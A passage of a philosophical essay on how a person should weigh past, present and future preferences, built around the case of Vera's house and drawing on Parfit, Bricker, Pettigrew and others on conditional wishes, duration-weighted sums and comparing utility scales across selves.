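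He gives no weight to past preferences as such, so the roller-coaster ride is worthless at fifty, whereas a poet who had given up trying to publish a finished collection would still gain something if a friend got it into print. The present choice needn't even serve a past aim. Jerry, a lawyer who nearly destroyed himself with drink in his twenties, can partly redeem those years by working with young addicts, because he will use what he learned then to help them. Dorsey's account can't easily explain this, since Jerry had no project in his twenties that the new job would complete.

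Whether Vera's past wish still counts then depends on what she did about it, which her case leaves open. If she merely wanted to keep the house, her past wish adds nothing and she should sell. If she spent twenty years restoring it, she has a reason not to undo that work. The strength of that reason depends on how much effort she made and how worthwhile her aim was, so the 40 would be a poor measure of it. Selling to a buyer who would look after the house might also preserve most of what she achieved.

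### Debts to earlier selves

Pettigrew is willing to treat selves rather like separate people, and he asks what a present self might owe to the selves who made its situation possible. His main example is about two people, Roshni and her grandmother. The grandmother worked long hours in manual jobs to put Roshni's mother through school, and later gave up painting and country walks to teach Roshni poetry, music and mathematics. Roshni leans slightly against going to university, but she knows that her grandmother, who has since died, wanted her to go. It would surely be reasonable for Roshni to let that wish outweigh her own slight preference.

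Pettigrew then returns to Blandine, the would-be musician who turned to physics. Her earlier selves stayed in to practise and study while their friends went out, and her university place is partly a result of their work. Pettigrew argues that if Roshni may take her grandmother's wish into account, Blandine may also take her earlier selves' wishes into account when friends invite her to join a band.

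Unlike Blandine, who gave up her ambition, Roshni's grandmother still held her wish when she died. Pettigrew answers that each of Blandine's past selves also kept its values for as long as it existed. People do say "I was a different person then" after a change like hers. But this reply depends on treating a person as a group of selves. Someone who thinks of Blandine as one continuing person can say that the ambition was hers to drop, whereas the grandmother's wish was never Roshni's to drop.

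So far, Pettigrew has argued only that giving weight to past selves' preferences is permissible. Under his *Beneficiary Principle*, a present self that has justly benefited from certain sorts of sacrifice by past selves has an *obligation* to give their preferences some weight. The principle is related to one that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls used to explain why people who benefit from public services should help to pay for them.

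The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick objected to principles of this kind by pointing out that nobody can throw books into your house and then demand payment. Pettigrew replies that an obligation can be real even if nobody may enforce it. He also imagines a group of captives who take turns making every decision for the group. Whoever is in charge ought to consider what the others want, despite never having agreed to this. The case closely matches Pettigrew's picture of a person as a collective of selves. But the duty comes from having power over others, as Pettigrew notes, and doesn't depend on anyone's sacrifice. If it carried over to past selves, it would also protect the child who wanted the roller-coaster ride. It may well not carry over, because past selves, unlike the other captives, don't have to live with the decision.

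Pettigrew thinks the weight a past self should get depends on how much it gave up. The present self's obligation to it is also stronger if the present self actively sought the benefit of that sacrifice, and it disappears if the benefit was unjust. He is unsure whether the size of the benefit matters. If two strangers spend an afternoon helping you look for your lost son, you seem to owe them equally, whichever of them finds him. But it also seems wrong that someone's enormous efforts could put you under a great obligation when they hardly helped you.

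Pettigrew worries most about the objection from moral blackmail. People sometimes do favours to create a debt, and he doesn't want the principle to reward them. He therefore counts an act as a sacrifice only if the person expects no compensation and would receive none even if their intentions succeeded, and he counts anything else as an investment. Roshni's grandmother made a sacrifice if she taught Roshni so that she *could* go to university if she wished, but if she did it so that Roshni *would* go, it was an investment and Roshni owes her nothing under the principle.

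This definition deals with blackmail, but it has a strange effect on past selves. Suppose Vera went without holidays for years so that she would never have to sell the house. Her earlier self was working for what it wanted, so its efforts were an investment and create no obligation to keep the house. If she had instead done this to be free to do whatever she liked later, her efforts would count as a sacrifice, and she would now have to give weight to her old wish to keep the house. For Dorsey and Kauppinen, the years spent working towards the goal are the ones that matter. It seems odd that an earlier self should have a stronger claim to the house because it was trying to leave the choice open.

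## Preferences that are conditional on still being held

Vera's earlier self could have left the choice open by wanting to keep the house only for as long as she went on wanting to. Parfit calls such desires implicitly conditional on their own persistence. For example, someone may want to swim when the moon rises, but only if he still wants to when it does. If he has lost interest by then, his earlier desire gives him no reason to swim. Parfit thinks that people can obviously ignore such desires once they are past.

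Vera could consider whether each of her past preferences was conditional on her still holding it. She might then not need to decide whether past preferences count in general.

### Conditional and hypothetical preferences

A preference that is conditional on still being held is easily confused with one that a person would have in other circumstances. Suppose a man would want to drive home if he got drunk at tonight's party. That preference is *hypothetical*, because he doesn't have it now. He does, however, already want a friend to take his keys if he gets drunk. This is a present preference about those circumstances, and it conflicts with the hypothetical one. Hare called any present preference about a hypothetical situation a "conditional preference", and Rønnow-Rasmussen warns against confusing the two.

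The swimmer's wish is also a present preference about possible circumstances, but it applies only to those in which he still wants to swim. Bricker makes this condition precise by comparing whole outcomes, including what the person will want in them. To find out whether someone's wish for dessert is conditional, Bricker compares only outcomes in which the person will be too full to want it. If the person would now rather not have the dessert in those outcomes, the wish is conditional, and the person's earlier and later selves agree.

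In symbols, let $x$ be getting the thing and $W$ be still wanting it when the time comes. Everyone who wants $x$ in the ordinary way has the first of these rankings:

$$x \,\&\, W \;\succ\; \neg x \,\&\, W \qquad\qquad x \,\&\, \neg W \;\succ\; \neg x \,\&\, \neg W$$

If the person also has the second ranking, the wish is unconditional. If not, it is conditional on its own persistence.

This definition avoids a difficulty that Shaw (2020) raises in *Desire and Satisfaction*. Read loosely, "wanted only if still wanted" is true of every desire, even a wish to leave one's estate to charity, since nobody wants a thing at a time when they don't want it. But Bricker's comparison is about what a person wants *now* for a future in which they have stopped wanting the thing, and people differ about that. Shaw prefers to call a desire conditional if it gives no reason for action once it is past. That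 reading wouldn't help Vera sort her preferences, because she is trying to find out whether her past wish still gives her a reason.

Philosophers also disagree about what happens to a conditional desire when its condition fails. In Shaw's example, Tom wants to eat but loses his appetite. It seems wrong to say that he satisfies his earlier desire if he then eats to avoid offending his host, or that he frustrates it if he goes to bed instead. Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley conclude that some desires are neither satisfied nor frustrated but cancelled. As *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008) explains, they think that every desire has both an object and a condition under which it applies. A child's desire for Santa to have a nice Christmas, for example, is cancelled because there is no Santa.

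Shaw thinks the puzzle comes from an ambiguity in the word "satisfied". It can mean that what Tom wanted has come about, or that his appetite has ended in the normal way, through eating. The dispute makes no difference to prudence, because on either account nobody has a reason to wake Tom to give him a sandwich.

### Whether imagining a preference means sharing it

Hare would have questioned the example of the man and his car keys, because he held that anyone who fully knows what they would want in a situation will now have an equally strong wish about that situation. Allan Gibbard named this principle *Conditional Reflection*. Daskal (2019), in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, records Hare's remark that Gibbard, unlike many writers, had understood him correctly. Hare based the principle on the view that the word "I" is partly prescriptive, so that thinking of the person in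 some situation as *me* already involves taking that person's side.

If the principle holds between a person's selves at different times, Vera couldn't fully understand her last fifteen years without now wanting, with a strength of 1, to have the house during them. She would then have a present view about those years, so even someone who thinks that only present preferences count would have to take the later wish into account.

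The principle would also work better here than in the moral argument Hare needed it for. Rabinowicz imagines a lecturer who wants to cycle to work, with a strength of 4, while two waiting students want him to drive, with strengths of 3 and 2. When the lecturer imagines himself as each student, he acquires wishes about what should happen if he *were* that student. But he isn't either student, so cycling today doesn't frustrate those wishes and he has no conflict to settle. Vera's last fifteen years, by contrast, will actually happen to her, and selling the house would affect them.

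The principle is most plausible for future pain, since it is hard to imagine an agony vividly, think of it as one's own, and not mind. It is less plausible for the man going to the party, who understands quite well that he would want to drive and wants someone to stop him. One could restrict the principle to preferences that aren't confused or corrupt, but that wouldn't exclude a case described in Shemmer's (2020) *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, in which a future self has lost all intellectual interests and lives to accumulate wealth. The present self doesn't think this pursuit illegitimate, but can't see its attraction. Shemmer is arguing against the philosopher David Sobel's principle that if one will later have reason to get something, one has reason to work towards it now. The case is just as awkward for Hare, since the present self doesn't seem to be ignorant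 of anything.

Hare could answer that this person doesn't *fully* know what the later life would be like. But if lacking a matching wish is enough to prove that, no example could count against the principle. Rabinowicz suggests treating the principle instead as a requirement of rationality, perhaps one for people who are ideally self-integrated and self-confident. This is more plausible, but people who expect their values to change may have little confidence in the self they will become. Daskal is unsure whether the principle holds for preferences, because he is unsure whether people can keep a critical distance from the preferences they imagine having, though the man who hands over his keys seems to keep one.

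Even if the principle were true, it would lend little support to Vera's past wish. Imagining herself as she was ten years ago might make her want the house kept *if she were that woman again*, but that wish isn't about what she should do with the house now.

### A rule based on the condition

The proposed solution to conflicts between selves has four steps:

1. List the person's preferences, noting when they hold each one and which time it is about.
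2. For each preference about another time, ask whether they meant it to stand even if they didn't share it at that time.
3. If they didn't mean it to stand, and they don't share it at that time, drop it.
4. Combine the rest.

Bricker comes closest to defending the whole procedure. He has conditional desires "struck out" when they clash with later ones, and combines the rest into his timeless ranking. He illustrates the difference with a man whose one passion has been to write a masterpiece and become famous after his death. The man finishes the book, falls fatally ill, and calmly decides that he cares nothing for posthumous fame. He can send the manuscript to a publisher or let it disappear.

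If all his earlier wishes were conditional, he should let it disappear, since that would please him now and frustrate none of those wishes. But Bricker thinks that if someone had asked him in his youth whether to leave the matter to his altered later self, he would have answered "definitely not!" His earlier wishes therefore still count, and they conflict with what he wants now.

The rule makes finer distinctions than Hare's, which would discard the writer's earlier wishes about publication simply because they concern another time. It also meets Bykvist's demand not to exclude past preferences just because they are past, since a preference about the past can have a similar condition. For example, an old man may be glad he spent his youth travelling, but only because he wanted to travel at the time.

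Parfit supports ignoring the conditional desires, but he is much less sure about counting the others. He imagines working for fifty years to save Venice and paying regularly into a fund to preserve it. During those years his two strongest desires are that Venice be saved and that he be one of its saviours, and he wants both even if he later stops caring. Then he develops a new passion and does stop caring. He has only a few years left to live, so if strength and duration both matter, his present and future desires may together count for less than the two he has lost. Anyone who gives equal weight to desires from every time may have to say that it would be irrational for him to stop paying, although he doesn't want to continue and never will again.

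The rule gives the same uncomfortable answer, because the test in the second step can only show that a wish's own conditions don't call for dropping it. Parfit's youthful wish to be a poet also passes the test, and few people think he had to go on writing poems. Rønnow-Rasmussen draws a similar conclusion. Setting aside the conditional preferences leaves fewer past preferences to consider, but it doesn't explain what to do with the rest.

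### Ideals

The rule would still be very useful if most serious conflicts involved conditional wishes. Parfit gives a reason to expect many wishes to be conditional. When people want something because they think it will satisfy them, getting it after the desire has gone would bring no satisfaction, so they naturally want it only if they will still desire it when they get it. Wishes for swims, desserts and roller-coaster rides are examples.

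Wishes that have nothing to do with one's own satisfaction are not conditional on still being held. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him about her life's ambitions. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, though he knows that they will never meet again and that his desire won't last. He wants her to succeed even if he has stopped caring by then.

In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist considers the hope that a person's possible selves would stop disagreeing if each knew enough about the others. For instance, a bachelor who favours marriage might see no point in it once he learned that he wouldn't favour it as a husband. Bykvist accepts that this works if the bachelor wants to be married only on condition that he would still like it. But he objects that someone who thinks matrimony is sacred doesn't think its value depends on whether people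 favour it. Bykvist's own wish to be honest likewise extends to a future in which he has become dishonest. He regards this independence as characteristic of ideals, and perhaps part of what defines them.

This seems right, because a man who wants to be honest only for as long as he wants to be honest has hardly committed himself to honesty. So the rule easily settles the dessert case but not disagreements about character, religion and politics, where people most need a rule.

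However, ideals may have another kind of condition. Whether someone means an ideal to bind him after he abandons it may depend on why he abandons it. Parfit finds it plausible that when people lose a desire because they have rejected the value judgement behind it, they can rationally ignore the old desire, unless they regard the change as a corruption. An honest man might want to stay honest if he merely grows lazy, but not if he comes across a good argument that honesty is overrated.

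Parfit points out that this reasoning also applies to the future. A person who can ignore values he has rejected will want to ignore values he expects to adopt but now thinks worthless. The honest man would then give no weight to the values of the liar he may become, so he would use almost only his present values.

### The Russian heir

In Parfit's most developed example, a young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks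 for her consent to revoke the document.

The young man's wish was plainly unconditional, so it passes the test. The older man's wish also passes, because he wants to keep the land when he asks for it. The rule implies only that both wishes count. If the wife refuses him, she goes beyond the rule by treating the young man's wish as decisive.

Parfit asks how the wife could believe that her husband can't release her from her promise. If you promise never to give me cigarettes, you may keep refusing when I beg, because addiction clouds my judgement. But the middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly, and most people believe that someone of sound mind can release others from any promise made to him. Parfit compares this to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later contrary order. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. So the wife can believe she is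 still bound only if she believes she made her promise to someone else, the young man she married, whom a later self has replaced.

The comparison with the general is a problem for the rule. Wanting a wish to stand even if one abandons it is much like ordering troops to ignore later orders. If the general can't give his first order extra authority, a defender of the rule has to explain why a person can give it to a wish. The defender could answer that the earlier wish only needs to be weighed against the later one and needn't defeat it. But the troops follow the second order without weighing it against the first.

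Parfit's explanation of the wife's loyalty avoids this difficulty by treating the loss of ideals as something like a death. That claim is much stronger than saying that people want different things at different times, and it would be odd to make it about Vera, who has only grown tired of a house. She also hasn't asked anyone for a promise. The Russian case may also be appealing partly because of its politics. If a young reactionary made his wife promise never to let him give land to the peasants, and then became a socialist at fifty, it would be harder to want her to stop him.

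### What Vera's past wish was

Vera's past wish to keep the house covered years in which she would no longer care about it, so the wish passes the test and still counts. If she counts it in full, she keeps the house. Suppose instead that she had wanted to keep the house only for as long as she went on wanting to. That wish lapsed when her feelings changed, so she leaves it out, and selling wins 18 to 15.

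The exact condition matters, because in two years Vera will want the house again. If her past wish was to have the house *whenever* she wanted it, its condition will be met during the last fifteen years. But adding the wish's 40 back to the total would seem to count her last self's preference twice. That preference already contributes 15, and someone with a wish like that is content to let her later selves decide.

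Her wish to keep the house might also have been partly conditional. It might have had a strength of 2 for years when she would still care, and a lower strength for years when she wouldn't. Keeping the house becomes the better option once her past wish counts for more than 7.5 per cent of its full weight, which is a strength of 0.15. So the weaker wish alone would change the decision if its strength were above 0.15 and it counted for all twenty years.

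Anything so faint would be hard to detect. The obvious method is to ask directly, as Parfit does about Venice and as Bricker imagines doing with the young writer. But nobody asked Vera at the time, and she now has to answer from memory while badly wanting to get rid of the place.

There may not even be an answer for Vera to remember. *Theorizing about desire* (2008) reports a suggestion by Liz Harman about people who want to be firemen when they grow up. Their wish may look conditional, but perhaps they just assumed they would still want the job. The paper replies that calling the wish conditional explains why an adult who has lost interest is no worse off for not being a fireman. That may be a good reason for a theorist of welfare to classify the wish as conditional. For Vera it would be circular, because she would be using the claim that her wish no longer matters to decide that it was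 conditional.

Rønnow-Rasmussen suspects that people have few conditional preferences, because they would require rather complex thoughts. He adds that changes of mind aren't clear evidence of them, because people may have kept the old desire and acquired a stronger new one. If that happened to Vera, part of her still wants to keep the house, and she should count that as a present preference. Shemmer argues that what people think they care about often differs from what they really care about, so even a sincere answer could mislead her.

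What Vera did might be better evidence than what she remembers. If she had signed a document that let her sell the house only with someone else's consent, she would clearly have meant to bind her later selves, as the Russian did. Her reasons for wanting to keep the house are also evidence. The wish was probably conditional if she enjoyed the garden, but may well have been unconditional if she wanted to keep the house because her grandparents had built it.

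She could also ask whether she wanted the house to stay in the family after her death. Parfit observes that people who expect no afterlife can't make a wish like this conditional on still having it when the time comes. But someone can want a wish to outlast her death without wanting it to outlast a change of mind. People who make wills, for example, want others to carry them out but also want to be free to rewrite them.

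## Weighting preferences by how long and how strongly they are held

Suppose Vera decides that her past wish was unconditional and deserves full weight. She still has to combine it with her other two preferences. The figures so far came from multiplying strength by years and adding up the results for each option. If $d_i$ is the length of period $i$ in years, and $s_i(x)$ is how strongly she favours option $x$ during that period (zero if she favours the other option), the score of $x$ is

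$$S(x) = \sum_i d_i \, s_i(x)$$

Dropping either factor gives a simpler rule. Vera could count only the years in which she favours each option, or add up only the strengths of her preferences.

| Rule | Keep | Sell | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years only | 20 + 15 = 35 | 2 | Keep |
| Strength only | 2 + 1 = 3 | 9 | Sell |
| Years × strength | 40 + 15 = 55 | 18 | Keep |

Counting only years is hard to defend, because keeping the house would win by the same 35 to 2 even if Vera now found it unbearable. Bricker rejects counting only years because the strength of a preference should also affect how much it counts.

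Counting only strength has a less obvious problem, which is that the score depends on how many periods a life is divided into. Keeping the house scores 3 when Vera's first twenty years count as a single period. If her attachment to the house had shifted slightly every five years, there would be four periods with a strength of about 2 each, and keeping would score about 9, level with selling. Such small shifts shouldn't matter so much. Multiplying strength by years avoids the problem, since splitting a period in two leaves its total unchanged.

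If periods count separately, their weight must be directly proportional to their length, or the scores will depend on how the years are divided. Someone who wants each extra year to count for less might instead weight each period by the square root of its length. Keeping would then win by only 12.8 to 12.7, but splitting the past into two decades would raise the score for keeping to 16.5.

That argument is about how to count duration and doesn't show that duration should count at all. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, suggests that giving past desires more weight because they lasted longer may be a weakness in a theory. His Venice case shows why, since the man's fifty years of devotion can outweigh all his future desires.

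### Bricker's theory

Bricker's theory of prudence has the same structure, except that each self rates whole possible lives. Take a person living life $w$, and let $U_{w,t}(w')$ be the value that they assign at time $t$ to some possible life $w'$. Adding up these ratings gives a first version of the timeless ranking:

$$U_w(w') = \sum_t U_{w,t}(w')$$

Strictly, this should be an integral, because a person's ratings might change infinitely many times. A strong preference counts for more because it makes a large difference between the ratings of two lives, and a lasting preference counts for more because it makes that difference at many times, so the formula has no separate terms for strength and duration.

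Bricker then divides the sum by the length of the life, because a sum can favour a longer life that the person never prefers. He gives the example of a man who has had a successful life and learns that he has incurable cancer. The man can live through a final year of deterioration or end his life now, and he has always thought that such a year would have no value. In Bricker's figures, he lives for either 51 or 50 years, and at every moment he rates the longer life at 100 and the shorter at 101. The totals are 51 × 100 = 5,100 and 50 × 101 = 5,050, so the longer life has the higher sum. In effect, its last year adds points for his earlier successes. The averages are 100 and 101, which match his preference.

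However, averaging can also go against a unanimous preference. Suppose an operation would give a woman a fifty-first year. Throughout her first fifty years, she rates the longer life at 101 and the shorter at 100. In the extra year she would be gloomier about everything and would rate them at 40 and 35. She would prefer the longer life at every moment, but its average is (50 × 101 + 40) ÷ 51, or about 99.8, while the shorter life's average is 100. Neither problem arises for Vera because she will live equally long whether she keeps or sells, so dividing by the length of her life doesn't change which option scores higher.

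Bricker doesn't offer any of this as a method people could easily use. He defines the prudent act as the one that would turn out best for the person, whether or not they could know which act that is. He takes no view on whether it is always rational to be prudent.

### Sleep and inattention

Bricker's sum covers every moment from birth to death, including time spent asleep. This makes sense if a preference is a standing state of mind. Pettigrew characterises the strength of a desire by its effects, with stronger desires causing stronger hope, greater disappointment and more willingness to take risks. A sleeping woman isn't hoping for anything, but she would be disappointed if someone woke her with the news that she wouldn't get what she wanted, so it is reasonable to say that she still has the desire.

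Leaving out sleep would make no difference in Vera's case if she always sleeps about the same amount, but counting only the time she spends thinking about the house would matter a great deal. Suppose she thinks about it for ten minutes a week in her calm years and two hours a day now. If we weight the strength of each preference by those hours, selling wins by about 13,100 to 480.

How much attention a person gives a preference seems to be the wrong measure of its weight. People think most about what is going badly, so this measure would favour frustrated preferences over satisfied ones. Someone can go years without thinking about their preference never to go blind, but that doesn't make it less serious.

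But if unnoticed preferences count, it can be hard to say how long they last. A man who decided at twenty that he wanted a burial at sea, and hasn't thought about it since, may still have that wish at sixty or may have lost it at some point without noticing. Bykvist's comatose author has no attitudes, though the author presumably still had some while asleep the night before. To apply a rule that multiplies by years, we have to decide whether a preference persists in the cases between these two. This problem affects Vera's case less than it might seem, because keeping wins if her past wish lasted just over a year and a half.

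### Mild wishes that last

Vera's later wish is one-ninth as strong as her present one, but under this rule it could still outweigh the present one if it lasted a few years longer. In a life of eighty years, even a preference with a strength of 0.25 could outweigh one held for two years at a strength of 9.

Parfit imagines an extreme case in which he can choose between fifty wonderful years, full of love and achievement, and an unlimited number of years that are barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. If we simply add up the desires he fulfils, the dull life eventually comes out better, because its total keeps growing. He compares this to what he calls the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people. He doesn't believe the longer life would be better for him, so he rejects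 theories that add up desires in this way.

Bricker's averaging would avoid that result if the person living the dull life rated it low throughout. It doesn't help when both options lead to lives of the same length, as Vera's do.

A better defence starts from how one measures the strength of a preference. Pettigrew describes the standard method, which comes from Frank Ramsey and from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. A person's worst outcome is given a utility of 0 and her best a utility of 100. If she is indifferent between a third outcome for certain and a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of the best and a 70 per cent chance of the worst, the third outcome has a utility of 30. These utilities reflect desperation because desperate people accept large risks. The economist John Harsanyi gave the example of someone who risks his life to escape a despotic government that had tried to keep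 him out of university. One can reasonably conclude that he values education very highly.

A defender of the rule can therefore say that anyone who thinks Vera's preference from her two bad years should win must think that 9 is too low a measure of its strength. Squaring the strengths would make selling win by 162 to 95, but it would count her desperation twice, since the 9 already reflects it.

This defence is convincing when one self makes the comparison, as when someone chooses a painful operation to avoid years of slight discomfort. None of Vera's selves has made such a comparison. The 9 comes from the risks she would take now and the 1 from the risks she would take later, and we can't tell from either self's gambles how the two numbers compare.

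### Creating preferences in order to satisfy them

A person can also raise her total by acquiring new preferences that are easy to satisfy. Suppose Vera could sell the house and take a pill that made her glad to be without it, with a strength of 3, for the last fifteen years. Selling would then score 18 + (3 × 15) = 63. Keeping would score only 40, from her past wish, because the pill would have removed the later wish to have the house.

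In an example of Parfit's, he offers to inject you with a drug so addictive that you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The injection gives no pleasure. The desire is unpleasant only if it goes unfulfilled for an hour, and you will always have a plentiful supply of the drug. You would rather not be an addict, and you will always mildly regret having become one. If the morning desire has a strength of 10 and your wish to be free of the addiction has a strength of 2 a day, each day adds 10 to your total and subtracts 2. A theory that adds up fulfilled desires therefore implies that Parfit benefits you by making you an addict.

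Parfit shows that ignoring every desire a person would prefer not to have would exclude too much. People in great pain have an intense desire for it to stop, and they would prefer not to have that desire, because without it they wouldn't be in pain. Ignoring the desire would imply that the pain isn't bad for them.

Parfit's own solution is to count only *global* preferences, which are about a whole life or about some part of it considered as a whole. Both before and after the injection, you prefer a life without the addiction. You already took the morning desires into account when you formed that preference, so they don't count separately. Global preferences also favour the fifty wonderful years, because Parfit thinks he would probably prefer them whichever life he had.

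In both cases, the person's global preference stays the same. Bricker's old man, who is disgusted by the youth he once wanted, has conflicting global preferences, and combining them might still require something like multiplying years by strength. Vera would have to start again, because her table lists what she wants done with a house but not which whole life she would prefer. Someone who longs to be rid of a house this year could still prefer, on the whole, a life in which she keeps it.

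Parfit's solution also depends on the addict's regret, which a different drug could remove. Bricker imagines a complacency pill that leaves people completely satisfied with their lives, whatever happens. Someone who now finds the idea of taking the pill abhorrent would have no objection after taking it.

Bricker's theory seems to recommend the complacency pill because it judges each life by the preferences the person would have in that life. He has a good reason for judging lives this way. Another of his pills would make someone the willing slave of a wicked master and make them prefer whatever actually happens to any alternative. They might rate their miserable life at −10 and every alternative at −20. If prudence only required living the life that one's actual preferences rank highest, taking the slavery pill would be prudent. Bricker's theory avoids that result by comparing the −10 with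 the positive rating they would have given their life without the pill. But someone on the complacency pill would rate their life very highly.

He considers letting all the people one might have become judge each of these lives, since most of them would presumably despise artificial complacency. He rejects this because they are "a pretty shabby lot", including someone who made every mistake one avoided. He concludes instead that a sharp enough break in a person's preferences amounts to death. The complacent person wouldn't be him, so the pill wouldn't satisfy *his* preferences.

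This answer depends on the break being sharp. If pills produced the same complacency over ten years, there might be enough continuity for the person to survive, and the theory would then recommend taking them. Bricker suspects that personal identity comes in degrees and says that a full theory would have to allow for this, but he doesn't explain how.

In *Preferences and Prudential Reasons* (2018), Dale Dorsey discusses a problem for the view that satisfying your preferences is what makes your life go well. On this view, prudence seems to be neutral between getting what you want and changing what you want to fit what you get. Dorsey finds this absurd, and he doesn't think the difficulty of changing preferences solves the problem, because we can imagine a pill that reliably changes them.

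Dorsey's example is Faith, an air force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the last set of tests, or she can take a pill that will permanently make her prefer to remain a pilot. Dorsey accepts that she would be equally well off either way, but thinks she should become an astronaut. In his view, her reasons come from the particular things that are good for her, and a high total of welfare isn't one of those things. Being a pilot will be good for her only if she takes the pill, so that benefit can't be a reason to take it.

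Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change...*, argues that the example of Faith is misleading because people dislike mind-altering pills, being an astronaut seems a greater achievement, and Faith's long-standing ambition could count in its own right. He replaces her with Riesen, who must paint his new house white or grey. Riesen had no preference until now. He prefers white, but would come to prefer grey if he thought about it a little longer. He would be equally happy living with either colour permanently. Dorsey's principle seems to imply that he should choose white immediately, which is hard to believe.

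Heathwood's other example is more damaging to Dorsey's principle. Steven is severely depressed and lives in Fargo, North Dakota, where he will stay. Either of two drugs would cure him completely, but one would make him prefer cold weather and the other warm weather. He doesn't currently care about the weather, or even about whether he will later like it. He should obviously take the drug that would make him like the cold, but he will have that preference only if he takes the drug, so Dorsey can't count the preference as a reason to take it.

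A more limited restriction might fit both Steven and the addict. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes "preference-affecting" views, which favour satisfying preferences but are neutral about creating new ones just to satisfy them. On these views, the addict's morning desires add nothing. If the view also treats creating a *frustrated* preference as a loss, Steven has a reason to avoid the drug that would leave him longing for warmth in Fargo. The same restriction would stop Vera from adding 45 to the case for selling by taking a pill. Her original sum would not change, because she will have all the preferences in it whatever she decides.

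### Whether strengths are comparable between selves

Every sum so far assumes that Vera's 9 and her 1 are on the same scale. The method of gambles can't establish this, because we can choose any numbers for the worst and best outcomes, as long as the best gets the higher number. If her present self's scale ran from 0 to 400 instead of from 0 to 100, her wish to sell would have a strength of 36 a year. Selling would then win by 72 to 55, though she would accept the same gambles.

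The same difficulty arises between people. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, point out that Agnes's preferences rank situations by how good they are for Agnes, and Brandon's by how good they are for Brandon. We can't tell from the two rankings together whether Agnes or Brandon is better off. They distinguish comparisons of *levels*, such as whether Queen Victoria was better off than a Roman slave, from comparisons of *units*, such as whether the difference between those two was bigger than the difference an extra scoop of ice cream makes to a child.

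Pettigrew credits R. A. Briggs with first raising the problem for one person's different selves, in 2015. Briggs doubted that a theory which equates well-being with satisfied preferences can easily compare a person's well-being before and after an experience that transforms what they want. The worry is that two sets of preferences don't share a scale merely because they belong to the same person.

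Vera's selves need only a common unit of utility, because adding 100 to all of her present self's utilities would raise the scores of keeping and selling equally. When the choice determines which self will exist, the selves' utilities also need a common zero. Suppose that Aneri now values conservation work at 6 and police work at 3, and that if she joined the police she would come to value them at 2 and 7. If her present self and her later self count once each, conservation scores 6 + 6 = 12, because her values would stay as they are, and the police score 3 + 7 = 10. Adding 3 to both of the police officer's utilities keeps the gap between them at 5 but raises the police score to 13, which is now higher than the score for conservation.

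Harsanyi hoped to find a common scale by asking people to imagine being someone else. If Aneri can say whether she would rather be Ben in one situation or Camille in another, and which gambles between such lives she would accept, her answers place Ben and Camille on one scale. She could try the same with her own past and future selves. Pettigrew doubts that this works when it matters most. A man who isn't a parent may be unable to judge whether losing his job now would be worse than being a parent whose child has lost a job. Another problem arises if Aneri's selves make these comparisons differently, because someone must then combine the results. Greaves and Lederman show that the corresponding task for different people is subject to a version of Arrow's theorem, a result about the limits of combining rankings.

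The *zero-one rule* removes the need to imagine other lives by giving every self's worst outcome a utility of 0 and its best a utility of 1. Pettigrew objects with the example of Michael, who keeps imagining new horrors. Each one becomes his new worst outcome and raises the utility of everything between it and his best, so his lemon ice cream becomes more valuable because he has thought of a worse form of torture. Kimmy's ice cream becomes less valuable because she keeps imagining greater delights. The rule also gives a strange result for Vera if keeping and selling are the only outcomes considered, because each of her selves then prefers one to the other with a strength of exactly 1. Multiplying years by strength then only counts years, and keeping wins by 35 to 2.

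A more promising idea is to look for things that both selves value equally. Pettigrew adapts this *fixed points* proposal from Jacob Ross's work on uncertainty between moral theories. Ross observed that two rights-based theories must agree about outcomes in which nobody's rights are violated, even if they disagree about how bad various violations are. Similarly, joining the police presumably won't change how much Aneri likes chocolate or vanilla ice cream. If she likes chocolate more, those two values could fix the zero and the unit.

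Pettigrew thinks this fails because utilities are assigned to complete outcomes. "Eating chocolate ice cream as a police officer" includes the job, which Aneri will value differently once she has it. Leaving the job out of the description doesn't help, because the value she assigns to eating chocolate ice cream is then an average over the jobs she might have while eating it. That average can change when she joins the police and becomes certain which job that is.

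What may stay the same is the *difference* that chocolate makes when everything else is equal. If $o$ and $o'$ are identical except that Aneri eats chocolate in one and vanilla in the other, then

$$U_0(o) - U_0(o') = U_1(o) - U_1(o')$$

where $U_0$ is her present utility function and $U_1$ her later one. This is the *fixed interval* proposal. It sets the unit, which would be enough for Vera, but not the zero, which Aneri also needs.

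Pettigrew's own proposal, *matching intervals*, compares how much a person's valuation of one outcome changes over time with how far apart they value two outcomes at a single time. Suppose Aneri now rates ordinary police work at 3 and police work with a very long commute at −1, a difference of 4. If joining the police would raise the value she places on ordinary police work by the same amount, her later utility for it is 3 + 4 = 7. Suppose she also now rates ordinary conservation work at 6 and conservation work with a four-day week at 10. If the value she places on ordinary conservation work would fall by that difference, her later utility for it is 6 − 4 = 2. These two matches fix the zero and the unit of her later scale, so nobody can add 3 to her later utilities to make the police win.

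Pettigrew thinks we can reasonably expect people to make such judgements, since they only have to compare differences and needn't introspect the absolute strength of a desire. But they still have to remember or predict how much they value something at another time, and their present mood may distort that. Aneri might also make one match before joining the police and a different one afterwards. In Pettigrew's view, strengths are real states with typical effects, so each judgement can be right or wrong, but that doesn't settle which one to believe. Looking at the effects may not settle it either, because someone can become more easily disappointed without wanting things more.

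Rough comparisons of strength are sometimes enough. If Vera's past wish counts in full, she should keep the house unless the strength of her present preference, relative to the others, is more than about three times what the table gives. If the past wish doesn't count, the margin for error is much smaller, and she should keep the house if she has overestimated the strength of her present preference by a little more than a fifth.

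## Treating a person's selves at different times as voters

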